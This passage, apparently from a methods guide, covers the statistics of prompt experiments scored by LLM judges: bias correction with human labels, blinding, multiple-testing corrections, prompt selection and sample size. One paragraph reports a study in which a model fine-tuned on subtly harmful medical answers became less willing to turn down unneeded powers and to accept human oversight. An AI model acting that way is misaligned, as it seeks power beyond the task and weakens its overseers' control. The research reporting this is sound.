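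Arawjo picked these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example can't be used to estimate how often published findings are spurious. But it shows that a study can still produce a spurious finding when it uses a panel of judges, checks a random sample and gets respectable agreement.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random sample of the answers, and the analyst uses the labels to estimate the judge's average error and remove it. For each dilemma, let $J_i$ be the difference between the two prompts according to the judge, and $H_i$ the same difference according to human raters. If people label all the answers to $m$ of the 200 dilemmas, the corrected effect is

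$$\hat\Delta = \bar H_m + \lambda\,(\bar J_{200} - \bar J_m).$$

The bars are averages over the labelled dilemmas or over all 200. Suppose the judge finds a gain of 4.5 points over all 200 dilemmas and 5 points on the 50 labelled ones, while the human raters find a gain of 1 point on those 50. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected effect is $1 + (4.5 - 5) = 0.5$ points. Because the labelled dilemmas are a random sample, the term in brackets averages zero however biased the judge is, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$. The software chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the standard error, which gives a useless judge a weight near zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that this method works without estimating $s$ and $f$.

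For the company's numbers at $K = 5$, the human labels for 50 dilemmas alone would give a standard error of 3.8 points. Adding the judge's scores lowers it to 2.8. That is still well above the 1.9 of the raw judge scores, but those scores are centred on the wrong value. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human-labelled items that would be equally precise without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/n)}$$

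Here $n$ is the total number of items and $\rho$ is the correlation between $H_i$ and $J_i$. In this example $\rho^2$ is about 0.57, so 50 labelled dilemmas give as precise an estimate as 87 would without the judge. Arawjo recommends aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. The company should also label at least 30 dilemmas, and must not use them to improve the judge's instructions, since the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the other dilemmas.

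The raters have to label the same dilemmas under *both* prompts. Suppose the company labels only control answers, correctly finds that $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, and applies these rates to both prompts by solving the first formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

The correction gives the correct share for the control, 70%, but gives 75.3% for the treatment. This increases the false effect from 4.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

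*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case, from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate was 14.9 points and its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, missed the true value. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases. The judge's accuracy may differ less between two prompts for one model, but the company needs labels under both prompts to find out.

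Prediction-powered inference also treats the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how errors in those labels carry over into the estimates of a judge's error rates. If the human raters also overrate long answers, the correction won't remove that part of the false effect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a program that saw only the surface form of answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Better answers may also look different, so this doesn't prove that appearance swayed the voters. Still, the company should give its raters specific criteria and have at least two people label each answer.

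### When judges disagree

Messing measured how much the choice of judge matters in safety classification. Three judges classified 141 items under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats, for 50,760 requests in total. The *item-by-judge interaction*, disagreement about particular items beyond any general difference in strictness, made up 43.9% of the variance. Prompt wording made up less than 5%, which is again a lower bound. The judges agreed on most items and disagreed on a small group of borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

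When Messing left out each judge in turn, the interaction still accounted for 33% to 45% of the variance, so the result didn't depend on one unusual judge. Using a single judge raised the variance of the overall safety score by 55%, whereas doubling the number of items lowered it by 17.8%.

These figures describe a single score, but the company wants the difference between two. If a judge is unusually strict about the damp cellar, it is strict under both prompts, and most of that cancels. The harmful disagreement is about how much the answers *changed*, which Messing's analysis doesn't separate out. The company can check for it by having a second and third judge score all the answers and calculating the effect for each judge. Widely different effects would be a clear warning, but similar effects would be weaker evidence than they seem because the judges may share a bias, as the six in Arawjo's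 example did.

The scoring format can also affect how much judges differ. When Messing's judges rated political answers from 1 to 5, general differences between judges made up 1.7% of the variance and the item-by-judge interaction 12.8%. When they chose between two answers, the shares were 20.7% and 29.7%. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole change. Still, a study that uses pairwise choices has more reason to use several judges, and it must also vary the order of the two answers.

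### Hiding the prompt from the judge

Knowing which prompt produced an answer may change the score a judge gives it. The evidence comes from studies of labels that name an answer's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges most often gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, regardless of who wrote it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% when they were labelled correctly to about 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. A label that names the prompt, such as "answer with ethics instruction", could plausibly have a similar effect.

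The company should *blind* the AI judge and the human raters to which prompt produced each answer. It should show them only the dilemma and the answer, without the system prompt or revealing file names, and mix the answers from both prompts in random order.

Blinding fails when the answer reveals the prompt. A reply that begins "Thinking of everyone involved, including the buyer" almost certainly came from the treatment prompt. The company can measure this leakage by asking another model, or a few people, to guess which prompt produced each answer. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably works, but if they are right 90% of the time, the judge can probably tell too. Deleting the revealing phrases would mean judging different text from what users get. Asking the judge a narrower question is usually safer, because a good overall impression is less likely to affect the answer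 to "Does the advertisement mention the damp?" than to "Is this answer honest?"

Even perfect blinding doesn't remove a judge's preference for long answers, because the judge can see the length without knowing the prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes a more direct check. The judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change after a small edit that alters that quality. The company could pad dishonest control answers to the length of the treatment answers, or add a sentence about everyone involved, and see whether more of them pass. It could also delete the mention of the damp from honest answers and see whether they fail.

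### Whether value questionnaires predict behaviour

The company could avoid using judges by giving the model a questionnaire that asks how strongly it agrees with statements about honesty, once under each prompt, and comparing the ratings. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but recent studies give little reason to think that the result would hold for the model's answers to users.

The study closest to a prompt experiment is *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). A prompt that gave models an agreeable persona clearly raised their self-rated agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001). The study also measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed. Agreeable people tend to conform more in this way, but the persona had no detectable effect on the models' sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). The two coefficients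 come from different measures, so their sizes aren't comparable.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires with the probabilities that eight open-weight models assigned to ready-made responses to real user queries. Two versions of a standard questionnaire ranked ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking from the response probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. Prompts that assigned the model an age, gender, education or political orientation shifted its answers on the longer questionnaire in much the same direction as real differences between human groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity to those differences was 0.60 for the questionnaire answers and −0.03 for the response probabilities.

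One reason may be that the models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item was about, but could almost never tell this for the responses to real queries. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers to personality items on the same trait became much less consistent. The company's instruction would make this problem worse, since a model told to consider everyone concerned can easily infer which rating of a statement about honesty fits the instruction.

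Contreras tested whether questionnaires suit language models better when the items describe behaviour typical of models, such as refusing harmless requests. Contreras gave 300 such items to 25 models, and human raters scored open-ended answers from the same models. The models' self-ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.09 on average, while AI judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.51. The highest correlation between self-ratings and human scores was 0.40, for verbosity, but its interval included zero. On how well a model adapts to the user, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores but at 0.18 with the human scores, so a researcher who validated the questionnaire against judges alone would have thought it worked for this trait. Contreras treats this gap as suggestive, because 25 models are too few to settle it.

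Questionnaires are imperfect measures of people too. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the correlation between stated values and decisions in scenarios was about 0.4 for people and not much lower, about 0.3, for models. *GYROval* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether fixed choices distort models' answers, and cites one study that found relatively consistent results across multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Fixed choices about what to do in a dilemma might therefore work better than statements about oneself. In Contreras's data, however, the two kinds of item produced unrelated rankings of the models, so the company couldn't substitute one for the other without checking.

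Most of these correlations concern differences between models or between values. To substitute a questionnaire for open answers, the company would need to know whether prompts that raise the questionnaire score also raise honesty in open answers. Schultzberg makes this argument about product tests in general. An easier measure can replace a harder one only if the effects of changes on the easier measure have predicted their effects on the harder one, over many comparable changes. In Schultzberg's example, a judge rated how clearly headlines told readers what they would get. Over 183 headline changes, the effects on these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. That weak link is not very surprising, since clarity and clicks are different things, but the link between what a model says about honesty and how it answers the seller could also be weak.

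## Many outcomes, many prompts and false positives

However the company scores its answers, it gets 12 results, one for each value. If its sentence affects none of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. If the company also tries ten wordings, it has 120 tests, and on average six of them will be significant even if no wording has any effect.

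### Which error rate fits which claim

Statisticians call a set of tests that belong together a *family*. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The company should control this rate if it wants to advertise every value that improved, because customers will believe each claim.

A researcher who screens the 12 values to pick a few for a larger experiment can accept an occasional false positive if most of the effects found are real. The *false discovery rate* suits this purpose. It is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

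Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together as a family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience", with 16 tests of its main claims in one family and 24 robustness checks in another. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) has separate families of 24 tests for harmful and harmless requests, while *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) corrects 408 comparisons together. When the choice is debatable, researchers can report both versions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports p-values adjusted over all 40 of its prompt comparisons and again over the 28 planned ones. The company's family contains all 12 values, even if the company only wants to write about fairness.

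### Three corrections, step by step

Suppose the company's 12 p-values are 0.0008, 0.003, 0.0045, 0.011, 0.019, 0.032, 0.041, 0.12, 0.25, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.83. Without correction, seven are below 0.05. The table compares those seven with the thresholds of three common corrections. The other five are above every threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
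| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| Findings | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$. Two of the 12 p-values are below this threshold. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the 12 separate chances, so the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the outcomes are related.

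*Holm's* method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer effects. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/12$, the next with $0.05/11$, the next with $0.05/10$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise because, if the first finding is real, only 11 values can still produce a false positive. If the first finding is false, the family already contains a false positive, and another doesn't raise the family-wise error rate. Here three values pass, and the method stops at the fourth, 0.011.

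The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the p-value at rank $i$ with a threshold of $0.05 \times i/12$, finds the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here that is rank 5, where the threshold is 0.0208. If the company accepts every result below 0.0208, it should expect at most $12 \times 0.0208 = 0.25$ false positives, which is 5% of the five results it found.

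This method can make an effect on honesty easier to establish for reasons unrelated to honesty. Suppose honesty is the value with $p = 0.011$, and the company adds ten outcomes that its sentence is bound to change, such as how often the answers mention other people. Honesty then moves from rank 4 of 12 to rank 14 of 22, and its threshold rises from 0.017 to 0.032. This dependence on the other outcomes is acceptable for a shortlist but not for a claim about honesty alone.

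The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent results and many kinds of positive correlation. Some values may be negatively correlated, though, for instance if kinder answers tend to be less honest. A more cautious version, which divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/12 \approx 3.1$, works under any correlation but would leave the company with a single finding.

Papers often report *adjusted p-values*, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. With 12 tests, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this method to a published table of nine models' scores on a test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, three were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs. All three had an adjusted p-value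 of 0.065, because Holm's method raised the lower values to match the highest. Their uncorrected values were probably between 0.02 and 0.03, so a reader who tested only neighbouring models without correction would have called all eight gaps real. Chandrahas had only total scores and couldn't compare the models question by question. A paired analysis might have confirmed some of the three gaps.

### Outcomes scored on the same answers

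Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary here because the company scores all 12 values on the same answers. If the model happens to mention the damp cellar in one answer, that answer will probably score higher on honesty, fairness and concern for others. The answer's tone may also lead the judge to raise several scores together. The random errors in the 12 estimates are therefore correlated, so false positives tend to occur together, and the chance of getting at least one is lower than if the errors were independent.

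A permutation test on the largest statistic takes this into account without requiring the analyst to estimate the correlations:

1. For every dilemma, calculate the difference between the two prompts on each of the 12 values.
2. For every value, divide the mean difference by its standard error, and call the result $t_j$.
3. Toss one coin per dilemma. On heads, swap the prompt labels of all its answers, which reverses all 12 differences for that dilemma together.
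4. Recalculate the 12 statistics and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The adjusted p-value for value $j$ is the share of recorded maxima at least as large as the observed $|t_j|$.

The single coin per dilemma is essential. Separate coins for honesty and fairness would destroy the correlation that the test is meant to use.

The gain depends on how strongly the errors of the 12 estimates correlate. Assuming normally distributed errors and the same correlation between every pair, the figures are:

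| Correlation | Chance of any false positive without correction | Threshold that lowers it to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.0043 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.0056 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the company would find three values in one step, instead of the two it would find with Bonferroni. The company could then repeat the test on the remaining nine, just as Holm's method loosens its threshold after each finding.

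Arawjo simulated eleven corrections on evaluation data. The simulations compare several models or prompts on the same items rather than several outcomes, but the correlation arises for a similar reason. For 30 or more items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, a stepwise test based on the largest statistic. This method can produce too many false positives when a yes/no outcome has fewer than five cases of the rarer result under any condition. If the model violated one of the company's 12 values in only three answers, Holm's method would be safer.

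### One main outcome, an overall test or an index

The simplest way to avoid the correction is to test fewer outcomes. The company named honesty as its main outcome before collecting data, so it can test honesty alone at 0.05. The gain in honesty of about 4.8 points at $K = 5$ has $p = 0.011$, so it passes. It failed under Bonferroni and Holm only because both corrections treat honesty the same as the other 11 values.

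The company can then test the others and keep the family-wise guarantee, provided it decided in advance to do so only if honesty passed. Holm's method on the remaining 11 gives three more findings, for a total of four. If the p-value for honesty had been 0.06, the company would have had to stop there, even with a p-value of 0.0008 for another outcome.

An *overall test* checks whether the prompt changes anything at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* uses Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's test, to check whether a model is equally likely to refuse requests under five different cues. For the company's 12 values, the analyst could add up the squared statistics and compare the sum with its distribution under the same label swaps. An overall test can detect many small effects even when none is significant on its own. But a significant result doesn't identify which values changed,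 and it doesn't justify testing them all without correction, because one large real effect can make the overall test significant while the other 11 values could still produce false positives.

An *index* averages the 12 scores into one. This helps when the prompt moves most values in the same direction. With a standard error of 1.9 points for each value and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average has a standard error of 1.4 points. But the index can miss effects that are concentrated in a few values or that cancel out.

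*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example of this, though it compares versions of a model rather than prompts. Kaplan trained a small open model on subtly harmful medical answers and tested whether it behaved worse on unrelated questions. A preliminary run covered seven dimensions with 47 questions, most of them in six paraphrases. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. But the score for turning down resources or powers that a task doesn't need fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting human oversight fell by about 16, though the second result was borderline. If the other five dimensions didn't change, two falls of that size would lower the average of all seven by only about 5 points, so the overall score was too noisy to reveal them.

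Picking the two largest changes out of seven favours dimensions whose scores happened to be low by chance in that run, so Kaplan then wrote 30 new questions for each of the two and reported only the results from those. On the new questions, the first dimension fell by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17), two thirds of the original estimate. Acceptance of oversight fell by less than 3 points in the same setting, which Kaplan treats as no more than suggestive. It fell by 17 points when Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the original finding may have been partly right. The other five dimensions had too few questions to rule out smaller changes.

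### Shrinking the estimates

The methods so far sort the values into findings and non-findings. A *hierarchical model* instead treats the 12 true effects as draws from one distribution and estimates its mean and spread along with the effects. It pulls each estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the estimates are noisy. If the true effects have variance $\sigma^2$ and every estimate has an independent error with standard error $SE$, the adjusted estimate is

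$$\text{mean} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + SE^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \text{mean}).$$

If all 12 of the company's estimates are improvements with a standard error of 1.9 points, its p-values imply that they run from about 0.4 to 6.4 points and average 3.6. With independent errors, chance alone would produce about that much spread even if the sentence raised every value by exactly 3.6 points, so the model would pull all 12 estimates almost to the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, chance would explain only about half the spread, and the model would pull each estimate roughly halfway to the mean, leaving them between 1.9 and 5.1 points.

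The company therefore shouldn't take the three significant results under Holm's method as evidence that its sentence affects only three of the 12 values. The data may fit a moderate effect on all 12 just as well. Shrinkage also relies on assumptions. Using the fairness results to help estimate the effect on honesty makes sense only if an instruction like this one plausibly affects both to similar degrees, and 12 values give only a rough estimate of how much the effects vary. Shrinkage also doesn't guarantee control of the family-wise error rate. It is better suited to estimating how large each effect is likely to be than to deciding whether each effect exists.

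### The best of ten prompts

Choosing a prompt by its results is also a form of multiple testing. Suppose the company tries ten wordings that all have no effect and keeps the best one. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the winner will appear to raise honesty by about $1.54 \times 1.9 \approx 2.9$ points. There is also a 22% chance that at least one of the ten shows a significant improvement. If the company compares all ten with the same control answers, the comparisons share some of their error, and the winner's expected apparent gain falls to about 2.3 points.

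Real wordings usually differ a little, so the winner's lead is partly genuine. The formula for shrinkage gives the genuine share. With a standard deviation of 4 points between wordings, a test on 200 dilemmas at $K = 5$ gives

$$\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 0.82,$$

so on average 82% of the winner's lead over the average wording would survive in a new test. With only 20 dilemmas, the standard error would be 5.9 points and the share would fall to 31%. Many people tune prompts on about that many examples.

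This loss is known as the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems where a model rewrites a prompt several times and keeps the version with the highest score. The experiments selected winners on 8 to 256 items and checked them on another 600. Across nine settings, the winners' scores dropped on the new items by about as much as a noise model of this kind predicts.

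Published scores may contain the same bias. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison and often take an instruction as part of the input. For most models, the published score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this *prompt hacking* and notes that it can happen without bad intent, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

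### Choosing the model, the judge and the analysis

Using a language model to label texts for a study, as the company's judge does, gives researchers even more choices. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A hypothesis might be, for example, that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They then compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

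For 94.4% of the hypotheses on which human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and make it significant in the wrong direction in 68.3%.

Multiple testing explains only part of this. A single combination with GPT-4o, chosen without looking at the results, gave a false positive for about 26% of the hypotheses, compared with about 5% expected from an unbiased test. The models made systematic errors that differed between the groups being compared, as when a judge passes more dishonest answers from one prompt than from another. Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rates for real and absent differences, and put the risk of a wrong conclusion at 31% for the best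 models and 50% for the smallest.

These figures assume the human-labelled result is correct, so a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model counts as an error. Mistakes were most common near the significance threshold, but they remained frequent well away from it. Better models made fewer mistakes, and the newest model in the study was from 2025. Correcting the estimates with human labels brought false positives down to the intended rate, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

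The company could have the same problem when checking its work. With three judges, two versions of the judge's instructions and two ways of scoring refusals, it has 12 possible results for honesty alone. If it looks at several before choosing one to report, the reported p-value is no longer valid.

### Specification curves

One response is to report every reasonable analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes the *specification curve*, in which the researcher lists the defensible combinations of analysis choices, sorts the resulting estimates by size and shows which choices produced each one.

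Such a curve can show that a result depends on the researcher's choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 specifications, which varied the model, the system prompt, the questions and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could select three models that all show anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

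Other results are more robust. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh had six models answer three questions from an American election survey while playing supporters of different parties. They varied the model, persona, question framing, temperature and other settings. The difference between the parties had the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications for the three questions. But on the better-posed questions, it was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the difference among real voters. Question framing mattered most for gun control, while the choice of model mattered most for the other two questions.

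The percentage of specifications that agree, such as 95%, is not the probability that the effect is real. All the specifications may share items or a bias, and a researcher can raise the percentage by adding minor variants of analyses that agree. To test the whole curve, the company could swap the prompt labels within dilemmas, rerun every specification on the swapped data, and repeat this to see how often chance produces a curve as one-sided as the real one. AI agents make it easy to generate the specifications. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with competing research perspectives produced 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare, all of which passed a methodological review.

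Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, re-examined seven claims and assumptions from his own study, which had ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt when asked repeatedly. Only the claim that a particular model was the least consistent remained strongly supported. That model ranked last in 99% of random resamples of the prompts, while the four models in the middle kept their places in only 27% to 48%.

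Some of Sarkar's results depended on choices that he hadn't recorded. He had measured some prompts more than once, and a different but equally reasonable rule for combining the measurements changed the scores of four of the eight models. The share of cases with perfectly consistent answers fell from 27.6% to 20.5%. He found all these problems without collecting new data, and says that the study was too small to support the 28 comparisons between models implied by its ranking. We can't estimate how common such problems are from one self-audit, but none of his choices was unusual.

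### Held-out items and preregistration

The most direct way to protect against selection bias is to choose on one set of items and measure on another. The company could choose its wording, judge and analysis on 50 dilemmas, then estimate the effect on the other 150. The standard error at $K = 5$ would rise from 1.9 to 2.2 points, but the estimate would no longer include the luck that helped the chosen combination win. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this separation even though choosing a prompt doesn't train the model, because the bias comes from choosing and reporting on the same data.

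The winning wording may happen to fit the particular dilemmas used to choose it, so fresh answers to the *same* dilemmas are not enough. At $K = 5$, this chance fit accounts for about a third of the error variance. The 150 dilemmas also stop being held out once the company changes the wording because it dislikes the results on them.

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting the data. It became common in psychology after a large project repeated published experiments. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. For experiments on language models, Vaccaro proposes recording the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the judge and its instructions, and how to treat refusals. The plan should also name the main outcome and state which analyses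 are *confirmatory*, meaning they test a hypothesis fixed in advance, and which are exploratory.

Preregistration works in studies with human participants partly because the data don't exist yet. But a researcher can run a prompt experiment in an afternoon, see the result and register the plan the next morning. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. This relies on honesty, but a researcher who wanted to hide earlier trials would have to lie about them rather than just not mention them.

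Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering an experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can test the plan in advance. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In the first, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. In the second, they judged which of two ordinary days of eating had fewer calories. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

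The second figure, 72.7%, is less impressive than it looks because random guessing would produce a similar one. A result counted as a false finding if the model picked the later day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. Random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so if the next model guessed, the finding would fail on it in 69% of cases. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold to detect small shifts, and also tested others. The procedure would still have blocked these findings, but testing on new items might have blocked many of them too.

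Moving to a new model also changes the effect being estimated, so a real effect could disappear along with the false ones. The company wants to know what its sentence does in its current assistant, and testing that assistant on new dilemmas is a better way to find out.

### The cost of correction

The main objection to correction is that it hides real effects. If the company's sentence truly raises a value by 5 points, an uncorrected test at $K = 5$ would detect it about 75% of the time. With Bonferroni's threshold for 12 tests, the chance falls to about 41%. A researcher exploring which values a prompt affects might therefore discard most of the effects worth following up.

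The objection is sound for exploration, but it supports leaving the results uncorrected only if the researcher labels them as leads. The company could report all 12 estimates with uncorrected intervals, state that it tested 12 values, and retest the seven with p-values below 0.05 in a second experiment on new dilemmas. Holm's method would then correct for seven tests instead of 12. The company has little excuse for presenting a lead as a finding, because it only has to write more dilemmas and pay for a few thousand answers, whereas a medical researcher may wait years for a second trial.

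A strict correction can also be the wrong choice when the company is checking whether its sentence makes the assistant worse on any of the other 11 values. A false alarm would lead to one more experiment, but a missed harm would affect every user, so the company should investigate even a fall with an uncorrected p-value of 0.04.

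## Sample size and claims of no effect

An experiment that is too small can miss a harm or an improvement. *Power* is the probability of a statistically significant result when the prompt has an effect of a given size. With 200 dilemmas and $K = 5$, the company's experiment has about 75% power if the sentence raises honesty by 5 points, but only 36% if it raises honesty by 3.

Low power also distorts significant results. Only estimates above about 3.7 points are significant, so if the true effect is 3 points, the significant estimates average about 5. A company that announced only significant results would typically overstate such an effect by two thirds.

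### The minimum detectable effect

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80% of the estimates to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the true effect must therefore be at least

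$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE.$$

The company's standard error at $K = 5$ is 1.88 points before rounding, so its minimum detectable effect is 5.3 points. A Bonferroni correction for 12 values replaces 1.96 with 2.87 and raises the minimum to about 7.0 points. Kaplan multiplies the minimum by 1.16 for 90% power instead of 80%, and by 1.29 for 95%.

The same rule gives the number of dilemmas needed to detect an effect $\delta$. With the company's variances, it is

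$$n = 2.8^2 \times \frac{0.0225 + 0.24/K}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting 3 points at $K = 5$ takes about 615 dilemmas. Miller uses this formula to suggest that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, enough to detect a difference of 3 points between two models. That example has no random variation between answers, but it assumes that the two models' scores correlate at only 0.5. Scores under the company's two prompts correlate much more strongly, so about 200 dilemmas would be enough with unlimited repeats.

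Software can give very different sample sizes depending on whether it accounts for pairing. The default formula in Chandrahas's package evalci treats the two sets of scores as independent. Under that formula, the company would need about 1,250 dilemmas, with one answer each, to detect a rise from 70% to 75%, while the paired design needs about 820. The package also offers a simulation that takes shared difficulty into account.

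### More dilemmas or more repeats

The company can estimate the two variances in a pilot, for example with 30 dilemmas and five answers to each under each prompt. The method is the same as for a single prompt, but applied to the differences between the two prompts. The variances between repeats under the two prompts should add up to about 0.24, and the 30 differences should have a variance of about 0.0705. Subtracting $0.24/5$ leaves about 0.0225 as the variance of the true effect.

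The best split between dilemmas and repeats also depends on prices. If writing and checking a dilemma costs $c_d$ and generating and scoring an answer costs $c_a$, the cheapest number of answers per dilemma and prompt is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.24}{0.0225} \times \frac{c_d}{2c_a}}.$$

Suppose a new dilemma costs 1 dollar and an answer 2 cents. The formula gives a $K^*$ of about 16. Below that number, the next dollar should buy repeats, and above it, dilemmas. The table shows the cost of detecting an effect of 3 points:

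| Answers per dilemma and prompt ($K$) | Dilemmas needed | Cost in dollars | Cost if the dilemmas already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,290 | 2,380 | 90 |
| 5 | 615 | 740 | 120 |
| 16 | 328 | 540 | 210 |
| 40 | 249 | 650 | 400 |

If the dilemmas already exist, one answer to each is cheapest.

A pilot of 30 dilemmas estimates the variance of the true effect badly: the typical error is almost as large as the variance itself, and about one pilot in ten would give an estimate of zero or less. The exact split matters little, though, because any $K$ from 10 to 25 would use at most 6% more resources than the optimum. Using a small pilot to decide which groups get more samples is riskier. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi, who showed that giving more samples to the groups that looked most variable in the pilot can be less efficient than an even split.

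The company should also set $\delta$ to the smallest effect that would change its decision, rather than to the pilot's estimate of the *effect*. With 30 dilemmas, that estimate has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

Results from earlier tests can replace a pilot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The average score on 40 tasks varies more when the tasks come from only a few projects than when they are drawn from the full set. Results from ten earlier AI systems predicted this increase in variation to within 3% for a typical new system, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. On mathematics templates, errors ranged from −13% to +16% for pilots with 15 original questions and from −38% to +20%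 for pilots with six.

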